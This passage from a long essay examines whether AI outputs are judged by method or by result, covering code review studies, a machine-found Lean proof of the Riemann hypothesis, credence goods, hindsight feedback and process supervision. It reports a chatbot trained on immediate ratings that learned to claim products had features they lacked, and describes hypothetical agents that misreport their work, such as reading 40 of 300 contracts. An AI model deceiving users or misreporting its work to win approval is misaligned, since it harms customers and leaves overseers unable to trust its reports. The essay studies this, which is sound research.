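Four changes are a very small sample, but faults outside the core function were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed, so reviewers could infer little from a pass about anything but the core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing changes mergeable, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the tasks.

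One of the tasks asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The human version goes through the string and stops when it reaches the end of the piece. The model's version first lists every boundary in the entire string, and it also checks the type of each argument, which the human version does not. Although the methods differ, the two versions should return the same text for ordinary input.

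METR's most important caveat is that the models had a single attempt. Human programmers normally submit a change, read the reviewer's objections and revise, and the 47 human changes had already been through that process. A model told to shorten its code and follow the project's style might well have done so. METR does not claim that the models lacked the ability to pass review, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The conditions were also somewhat artificial, because maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human change that the project had already merged. Such recognition would have raised the 68%, making the true adjusted gap smaller than 24 points.

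METR also had no group of users to compare with the maintainers. Maintainers have to look after the code they accept, so a programmer of equal skill with no stake in the project might have been more lenient. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists reject work that passes its tests, but weaker evidence that they do so because of their training.

Both models and benchmarks have changed since METR's study. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, introduced a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That figure isn't comparable to METR's 33% because the tasks differ. It also doesn't measure craft alone, since a change can miss the standard because it doesn't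 work. But by that standard, the best models still had plenty of room to improve in late 2026.

METR points out that open-source projects may change their standards as AI agents write and review more of the code. The earlier study raises the possibility that documentation and formatting will matter less to agents with better memories and faster typing, although METR thinks this somewhat unlikely. If such rules disappeared once people stopped reading the code, that would be good evidence that they had always been conventions.

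### A proof that no person has read

Software tests are far from perfect checks, but mathematics now has something much closer to one. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

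The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.) Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks, in which a second checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations.

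Mathematicians seem to value a readable argument as more than evidence that a theorem is true. Although the theorem is proved, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told *The Register*, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

That is a little too strong, because Alpöge could say something about why. He describes the argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov used for a related problem, and he identifies the new ingredient that makes it work for whole numbers. But he admits that he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He held back a version in ordinary language because he considered it unreadable. Its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than one half must be either greater or less than one half. He said this version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians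 Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that number a joke, and gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

A 940-page proof of the hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. McBurnett recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo's proof was written for people to read, but only the other proof, which nobody could read, worked. Before computers could check proofs, mathematicians had to read an argument both to find out whether it was right and to learn from it, so it was hard to tell which they cared about.

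De Toffoli and Duede hold in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that understanding is part of a proof's purpose. They argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows one gains a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, and learns ideas to use elsewhere. Mathematicians have long explained why such arguments are reliable by saying that they could in principle be written out as formal proofs, so many regard the formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

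Their point about taking someone's word has some force. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, but they learn only that a program accepted it. However, the difference from older practice is one of degree, since De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians routinely trust colleagues for results outside their own field. Their point concerns what a mathematician should want besides the truth of the theorem, and it gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

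Three months before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that solving problems is only the visible part of the job. Somebody also has to verify the solution, explain it clearly, get other mathematicians to understand and accept it, and work it into the textbooks, with what he calls the right proof replacing the first one. These goals used to advance together, so mathematicians could count solved problems and trust that the rest would follow. AI can now produce solutions much faster than people can absorb them. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

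Part of this case rests on convention, meaning what helps people work together. Many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have digested the underlying theory, and AI models learned from the tidy textbooks that resulted. But Tao also quotes William Thurston, who in 1994 measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. On that view, understanding is valuable in itself, and people would still need it even if every theorem could be checked perfectly.

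A mathematician who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis holds wants a different result from one who only needs to know that it holds, which complicates the claim that experts value the method and users the result. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and anyone relying on them needs only a certificate that it is true. Specialists also differ in how they rank these goals. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A computer-checked proof meets that standard almost completely.

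### Shortening and explaining a correct proof

The main reply to the charge of an empty triumph is that a correct proof is also something people can study. Alpöge expected massive simplification from the start and said he meant to understand the argument and write it up properly. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewrite of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein reports that it passed the same kinds of checks. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems within ten days of the announcement, assuming three published theorems hold. So other people could build on the argument with AI's help before anyone had fully explained it.

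Explaining the proof is going more slowly. The readable edition of the rewrite is 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof doesn't in itself make it clearer. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical terms but proves none of them outright. McBurnett also mentions a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that lists the steps it assumes without proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

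Mathematicians save space by proving a useful fact once, as a lemma, and citing it wherever they need it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared large collections of formal proofs with versions that use no such shortcuts. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, against 73% for the proofs in Mathlib. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were closer, at 55% and 86%, so automation accounts for only part of the difference. A good lemma also often isolates an idea that readers can use in other problems.

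Specialists may find AI proofs hard to read partly because the style is unfamiliar. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs using *Elements*, Euclid's ancient geometry textbook. The earlier results cited in separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those cited in the human proofs. If unfamiliarity is part of the problem, readers may get used to the AI style, or developers could train the models to follow human habits instead.

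Alpöge's 60,000 pages suggest that translating a proof into English is not enough to explain it. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) distinguishes between formal mathematics written to certify a result and formal mathematics written to communicate it. A program can fairly easily turn a formal proof into sentences, but those sentences will still only certify the result. Explaining it requires knowledge of the mathematical context and the reader, which, according to the paper, will probably be much harder for AI. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the more basic question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. As a practical answer, *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) proposes giving AI-generated solutions to groups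 of interested researchers, who would work through them, trace which ideas are new, and publish only what they had understood.

I think the reply about studying and shortening the proof shows that it isn't "empty", but much of De Toffoli and Duede's case still holds. If the proof's worth lies partly in what people will learn from it, somebody still has to explain it, and a reward for passing Lean's checks gives no credit for explanation. Developers who want explanations would need mathematicians to judge them, either whole or step by step (a choice that belongs under the topic of process supervision).

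Tao warns that this reward could also go wrong. In a human proof, the parts that gave the author trouble usually leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help the reader see where to slow down. A model trained to please readers may remove these traces and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Mathematicians might then approve of a proof on sight and learn less from it than from a clumsier one.

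### Lay people also care about process

Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that ordinary people also care about method, despite the common claim that they care only about results. This evidence began with research on disputes. In the experiments behind *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker put participants through simulated legal cases. In some cases each side controlled the presentation of its own evidence, and in others the court's investigator did. Participants generally thought the procedure fairer when the parties had control, and were more satisfied with the verdict, even when they lost.

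Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He used interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, and about half of them gave a second interview a year later. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got what they wanted.

Thibaut and Walker thought that people wanted control over the procedure because it helped them to get a fair outcome. If so, a good procedure is valuable as a means, and people who are guaranteed a fair outcome should not need it. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley came close to testing this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They let some participants give their opinion about a work target after the experimenter had set it. These participants rated the procedure as fairer than did those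 who had no say, but less fair than did those who had spoken beforehand. Being heard kept at least some of its value when it could not change the result.

These participants were subject to a decision, which is different from judging a product. Someone whose loan application an AI system rejected may care a great deal about how it decided, but the user with the faulty invoice probably doesn't feel wronged by a rounding function.

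Research on effort is closer to how people rate AI outputs. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and three colleagues showed participants a poem and told them that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated it more highly. An experiment with paintings gave a similar result, among self-described experts as well as novices. In a third experiment, with pictures of medieval armour, the supposed effort influenced people more when the picture was blurry. In 2023, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments with mixed results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

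The blurry pictures suggest that people use effort as evidence of quality, relying on it most when they have trouble judging the quality for themselves. METR's maintainers did something similar when they read code to find faults that the tests had missed. But the maintainers could see the actual method and knew how to read it, whereas Kruger's participants had only been told a number of hours. Chatbot users are often in the same position as Kruger's participants. They see a long answer, a progress bar or a display of the model's working, and few of them can tell how much of it contributed to the result. A reward model trained on their votes could learn to favour signs of effort, which a model can produce without doing more work.

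## Results at once, results checked and quality over time

A user who cares only about results can judge them at different times. In the invoice example, the user sees the right total when the AI model's fix arrives and clicks the thumbs-up, which is approval on sight. Somebody may then test the program on twenty other invoices and compare its totals with figures worked out by hand. If they match, the test has confirmed the success. By the end of the year, the user also knows whether the books balanced and whether customers complained, and so how much the fix helped.

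People call each of these a good result, but work can achieve one without the others. The hard-coded total gets approved on sight but leaves the other invoices wrong. A real fix to the rounding function might pass the test on all twenty invoices and still fail in March, when a customer first pays in yen, which has no cents.

A test is better evidence than a quick look, but only about what its author thought to check. A test that opened only the reported invoice would pass the hard-coded total, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their projects' tests. The user wants the benefit that comes after use, but rewarding that benefit is difficult because it comes late, depends partly on luck and on what the user does with the output, and sometimes is never known.

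### Services whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea and gave the example of an appendix operation. The operation's value depends on whether the appendix was diseased, which a patient who recovers well cannot tell. A diner, by contrast, knows by the end of a restaurant meal whether it was good.

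*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a later paper on the same problem, adds the example of brake shoes. New ones work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out, so working brakes are no evidence that the garage was honest. Bad outcomes can be just as uninformative. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was healthy at the last check-up, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something.

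Some work that people give to AI models is like this. A coding agent may report that it had to rewrite an entire module, and the program works afterwards, but the user cannot tell whether the rewrite was necessary. An agent that reports finding no problem clauses in 300 contracts may have read only 40 of them, and if no dispute arises, the client never finds out. Other examples are the security of a login page that nobody attacks and advice about a rash that would have cleared up anyway. A recipe or a set of travel directions is closer to the restaurant meal.

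Whether something is a credence good depends on who is judging it. The patient cannot evaluate the appendix operation, but a pathologist who examines the removed organ can. This fits Darby and Karni's definition, under which assessing the quality takes additional, costly information. That is a reason to pay for expert raters that is unrelated to taste, but it applies only if the experts get that information. For the contracts, they would need the contracts themselves and a record of what the agent opened.

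When buyers cannot tell good work from bad, careful and careless sellers charge the same price. Careful work usually costs more to do, so careful sellers may leave the market. Something similar can happen in training. If the judge cannot tell whether a model read 300 contracts or 40, the model gets the same reward either way, and training does not favour the extra work.

### How many defects a judge has to notice

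A judge who notices more defects will not necessarily prefer the better model. Suppose a developer is choosing between two trained versions of a model, policy A and policy B. Policy A has a defect in 5% of its answers, and judges approve of 70% of the answers in which they notice no defect. Policy B has a defect in 20% of its answers, but its writing is more polished, so judges approve of 80% of the answers in which they notice no defect. Judges never approve of an answer when they notice a defect.

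Let d be the share of defects that the judge notices. The approval rates are then:

A: 0.70 × (1 - 0.05d)

B: 0.80 × (1 - 0.20d)

| Share of defects noticed | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 30% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| 80% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 64.0% |

The judge picks A only if they notice more than 80% of the defects. An expert may notice several times as many defects as an ordinary user, but one who notices 60% and likes polish as much as everyone else still picks B. A reward built from this expert's approvals would favour the policy with four times as many defects.

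If judges had no preference for polish, they would approve of both policies equally often when they noticed nothing wrong. They would then approve of A more often overall at any detection rate above zero. If they caught only one defect in a hundred, the difference would be slight, and the developer would need a great many votes to see it.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how much polish raises approval. If it raises B's approval only to 75%, a judge must notice about 43% of defects to prefer A, and the same expert now chooses correctly. If it raises B's approval above about 83%, even a judge who notices every defect prefers B. With the original figures, a lenient judge who only halved approval for a noticed defect would also prefer B at every detection rate.

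So a developer who hires experts because they notice more defects may get little for the money unless something also reduces the influence of style, such as instructions to ignore it. The example also makes the judge's task easier by assuming that defects are equally noticeable in both policies. A polished explanation may well make an error harder to spot, which would increase B's advantage.

Waiting also raises the detection rate and requires no expertise. The user with the hard-coded total, for example, regrets it once the next invoice comes out wrong.

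### Asking for the rating after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a later rating changes what a model learns. They built an artificial shop in which a chatbot advises a customer on three products, such as three televisions. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product. The customer cannot see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Some features are missing from the table, so an honest chatbot cannot answer some questions. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves.

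The researchers scored each visit for true utility, the customer's actual benefit. Leaving without a purchase scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores -1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable television scores 1 and one that costs twice as much scores 0.5.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge, who compared two conversations and picked the one with better service. In the ordinary condition, it judged right after the conversation. In the hindsight condition, it first saw a simulated outcome that showed whether the purchased product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task to train small chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and repeated the exercise with restaurant recommendations and online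 courses.

The same judge, with the same preferences, voted in both conditions. The experiment therefore comes close to changing only when the judge votes, although a judge who votes later inevitably sees more.

After training on immediate feedback with online reinforcement learning, the Llama-2 chatbot earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1. Its customers' true utility averaged -0.71, so they would have been better off leaving the shop. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. The gap between satisfaction and utility arose because the judge had nothing to check the chatbot's statements against. Careless rating criteria do not explain it, since the instructions for the satisfaction rating explicitly mentioned accurate information.

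Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and had half of them shop with each kind of chatbot, this time based on Llama-3. The participants rated the service after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
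| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same on first impression, but the ratings differed by more than a full point once people knew what they had bought. The raters were ordinary people recruited online. They could give a useful verdict without becoming experts on televisions, as long as they knew whether the television had 8K resolution.

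Hindsight is unusually easy in the shop, however, because the researchers assigned each participant a requirement and a single fact settled whether a purchase met it. In most consultations the consequences unfold over months. Liang and colleagues prove that the more months a simulation covers, the closer a judge's hindsight preferences come to those of somebody who sees all the consequences, but their bound also shows how many months it may need to cover. If each later month counts for a fraction γ of the month before, a simulation of N months can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in benefit. A one-year simulation can therefore miss up to 25% if γ = 0.9, and up to 88% if γ = 0.99, which might suit a decision about a career or a building.

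The simulation may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do little harm because the chatbot's words do not influence the simulator, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading it. As evidence, they report that replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model reduced true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. Their argument addresses deception better than bias. A simulator that always overestimated the value of extended warranties would reward a chatbot for recommending them, whatever words it used. Training would then exploit the simulator's errors, as Gao and colleagues found it did with a reward model's.

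The team reports a failure caused by incomplete hindsight. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and the table did not say whether option C did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A and got adjustable racks, so nothing in the outcome looked wrong, and the true utility was a respectable 0.81. The simulated outcome covered only the purchased product, so the judge could not learn about the cheaper dishwasher. For this customer, the advice about price was a credence good, much like the brake shoes. Liang and colleagues also tried full hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information, but outside an artificial shop nobody has a complete table of the alternatives.

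There is also some doubt about how well the simulated judge stands in for people. It matched the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios where the researchers compared them, but that result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of around 70%. The chatbots were also small models, far weaker than those in use in late 2026. Better models can simulate consequences more accurately, but they can presumably also find subtler ways to look good in the simulation.

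### What happens to AI-assisted code

Software projects record what happens to code after people accept it, so researchers can judge that code in hindsight. Three studies have used such records or set up their own follow-up, and their results appear at first to disagree.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They compared how these projects changed with how similar projects that had not adopted it changed over the same months. They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it and scores how hard the code is to follow.

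*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment. Developers first added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

Hao He also led the third study, with two co-authors from the Cursor study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output here means the number of proposed code changes, and the main sign of poor quality is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one.

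| Study | Who or what | Effect on speed | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues on Cursor | 806 projects with Cursor, 1,380 without | 29% more lines added on average, with a significant gain only in the first two months | 30% more warnings, 42% more complexity |
| Borg and colleagues | 151 developers, 75 of them in the second phase | Median time 31% shorter with AI in the first phase | No significant difference for the next developer |
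| He and colleagues on one company | 802 developers | Changes per developer up 2.09 times | No rise in the share of changes that were reverts |

The increases in warnings and complexity in the Cursor projects seem to have come mostly from producing more code, with a smaller part due to code that was harder to follow. SonarQube adds up both measures over a whole project, so the totals tend to grow with the amount of code. When the team allowed for the size and pace of each project, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. Some warnings may also be false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that a complexity score designed for human programmers may penalise patterns that an AI agent handles easily.

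They also looked into why the speed gain disappeared. In their estimates, complexity and warnings do slow later work, but complexity would need a roughly threefold increase to cancel the gain, and the observed increase was only 42%. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and stopped using it. They cannot confirm this from their data, because they identified Cursor projects by a configuration file, which shows that somebody set the tool up but not how much anyone used it.

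The experiment by Borg and colleagues measures maintainability most directly, by having other developers change the code. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI assistance may have helped the next developer considerably or hindered them somewhat, but the result shows no sign of severe harm. The team had planned for at least 128 people in this phase but got 75, which gave the experiment a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

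The study has two limitations that a larger sample would not fix. The analysis included only developers who submitted a working solution, a third of those assigned to the second phase, so it has no completion times for anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing. The quality score, CodeHealth, is an average over files, so it does not fall just because there is more code. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library, and got the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. SonarQube's totals, unlike CodeHealth, would change with added code of this kind, which may explain some of the apparent disagreement between the studies. The participants also used the assistants of late 2024 on a task that most finished within five hours, and technical debt usually takes longer than that to cause problems.

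The company study covers 28 months and involves much better AI tools. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the researchers' cautious estimate, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase and company-wide trends account for the rest. Revert rates stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change than to add features.

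A revert happens only if somebody notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The revert rate is therefore the defect rate multiplied by something like the detection rate d. If 5% of changes are defective and people revert 60% of those, 3% of all changes are reverted. If 6% are defective and people revert half of those, the revert rate is still 3%.

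There is some reason to think that detection of defects got worse. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than new features, by 2.6 times against 2.1 times, though the researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. But weaker review should let more defects through and so cause more reverts, and reverts did not rise. The researchers seem broadly right to conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and to accept that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

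The decline in human attention appears to extend beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had roughly halved since early 2024. Longer changes could lower this ratio even if reviewers were as careful as before, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, a developer who trains a model on merge decisions, hoping to teach it maintainers' standards, should check how carefully the changes were reviewed.

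The three studies can all be right. Projects can accumulate more code that is slightly harder to follow, while a newcomer extends a small application without trouble and a company undoes no more of its changes than before. Two of the three teams followed code for many months, but none of the three asked users whether the software had got better.

### Good decisions with bad results

Waiting for the outcome has its own drawback, because outcomes depend on luck. If 92% of patients survive an operation, a surgeon's advice to have it is equally good whether or not a particular patient survives. People find this hard to accept. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and told them the outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no further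 evidence of the decision's quality. They still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good.

The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that outcomes changed people's ratings.

*Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, reports that outcome bias and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been predictable, have independent effects on how people evaluate decisions. Reminding judges how uncertain things looked beforehand may therefore not be enough to cure outcome bias, because a judge who remembers that nobody could have known may still mark the decision down.

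This matters more for some uses of hindsight feedback than for others. Luck played little part in the artificial shop, because the chatbot usually knew whether a television had 8K resolution, so a bad purchase usually meant bad advice. But a medical chatbot that gave the right advice about the operation would sometimes get a terrible rating. Training on those ratings would favour whatever advice avoids blame.

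Averaging over many outcomes removes much of the luck. Suppose one treatment helps 75% of patients and another helps 70%. If a judge compares one patient on each and their outcomes differ, the better treatment comes out ahead only 56% of the time. With 1,000 patients on each, it has the higher success rate more than 99% of the time. Developers are in a better position here than Baron and Hershey's students, who judged single cases. Training uses many examples, and a simulator can generate many outcomes for the same piece of advice, though it needs to get the odds right.

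A long experiment with human forecasters supports the idea that people, too, can learn from results if they get enough of them. Earlier research had mostly found that holding people accountable for their reasoning improved their judgement, while holding them accountable for outcomes worsened it, for instance by making them cling to failing investments. But most of those experiments lasted a single session, which gave participants little chance to learn. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts as news came in.

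Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. The researchers had expected something like this, because people who have to show that they reason in the approved way can safely follow the guidelines, whereas people accountable for accuracy have to find out what works. But the process group explained their thinking in ways that helped others forecast better. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge more effectively than the outcome group.

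The comparison depends on how good the process standards were. Chang and colleagues concede that a defender of process accountability can always object that the guidelines were too vague or did not suit the task. Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports that holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance, and sometimes made it worse, on tasks that were highly politicised or where chance played a very large part.

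Forecasting tournaments suit outcome accountability unusually well because every question gets a clear answer within months. Buyers of credence goods get no such answer, and for rare disasters the answer comes too late. If a model's way of configuring servers causes a catastrophic failure once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 1,000 uses will show nothing wrong. An engineer who reads the configuration and sees that it makes no backups can object before the first failure.

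## Process supervision: rewarding the steps

An engineer who objects to missing backups judges the work before it has produced a result. Process supervision turns judgements like this into training rewards by scoring each step a model takes towards an answer. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer or product.

The distinction between process and outcome supervision is a poor match for the one between experts' interest in method and users' interest in results, because developers can also get step labels from people who are not experts, or compute them without asking anyone. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a solution divides easily into lines and a program can check the answer.

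### From step labels to a score

Developers first have to decide what to ask the people who label steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. They asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so each label describes the whole solution up to that point.

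In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers rate each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative and stop at the first negative one. A positive step was correct and moved the solution forward. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress, or was valid but a poor suggestion. The labellers knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one route.

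The same approach works for tasks outside mathematics. For *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators followed a model as it used search engines, calculators and other tools. They marked each action as reasonable or not and rewrote the unreasonable ones before the model continued.

A process reward model is usually a language model that reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts that step's label. Training raises the probability it gives to the recorded labels. An outcome-trained reward model can have the same design, but developers give every step the same label, based on whether the final answer was right.

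To compare whole solutions, developers must combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct to estimate the probability that all of them are. Another option is to take the lowest score. Multiplying can favour a shorter solution even when its steps score lower. A four-step solution with 0.90 for every step has a product of 0.66, while a ten-step solution with 0.95 for every step has a product of 0.60. Taking the minimum would favour the longer solution here. The choice hardly mattered in their tests, where selecting solutions by product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by minimum solved 77.6%.

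### A right answer from two wrong steps

Suppose an electrician charges $90 an hour, works for two hours and twenty minutes, and adds $15 for parts. A model works out the bill:

1. Two hours cost 2 × $90 = $180.
2. Twenty minutes is a fifth of an hour.
3. A fifth of $90 is $30.
4. The bill is $180 + $30 + $15 = $225.

Twenty minutes is a third of an hour, and a fifth of $90 is $18. The two errors cancel, so the bill is right.

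An answer check gives this solution full marks. Uesato and colleagues' annotators would mark step 2 as the first mistake, so steps 2, 3 and 4 would all count as incorrect, although the addition in step 4 is correct. Lightman and colleagues' labellers would stop at step 2 and not judge the later steps.

A process reward model might score the four steps 0.98, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90. The solution gets a low score whether we take the product (0.03) or the minimum (0.10). The average is 0.57 because the high scores offset the low ones. Averaging also rewards padding, since six more trivial steps at 0.98 each would raise the average to 0.82 without correcting anything.

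### The two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To qualify, annotators had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and only 21 of 91 candidates passed. The team later discarded the work of four of the 21 because they disagreed too often with others, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

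The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that a model got wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. To estimate it, annotators checked 200 correct answers from each model.

In the main outcome condition, the model trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the main process condition, it learned to imitate the dataset's written solutions. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and the team chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

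| How the model learned | How the team chose its answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| By imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| From right final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| By imitating written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
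| By imitating written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| From an outcome-trained reward model's scores | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

Outcome and process supervision led to similar rates of final-answer errors but quite different rates of reasoning errors. The ranges for reasoning errors are wide because annotators often disagreed about whether a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. The low end of each range counts only errors that both annotators saw, and the high end counts errors that either saw. The model trained on final answers made more reasoning errors by both measures.

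Some of these errors are in the wording, not the calculation. In one example, which the team chose because it was bad, the model correctly works out that a man needs 12 face masks for two days, but writes that "there are 2 days in a day". The arithmetic is good enough for someone who only needs the number, but the wording might baffle a pupil trying to learn the method.

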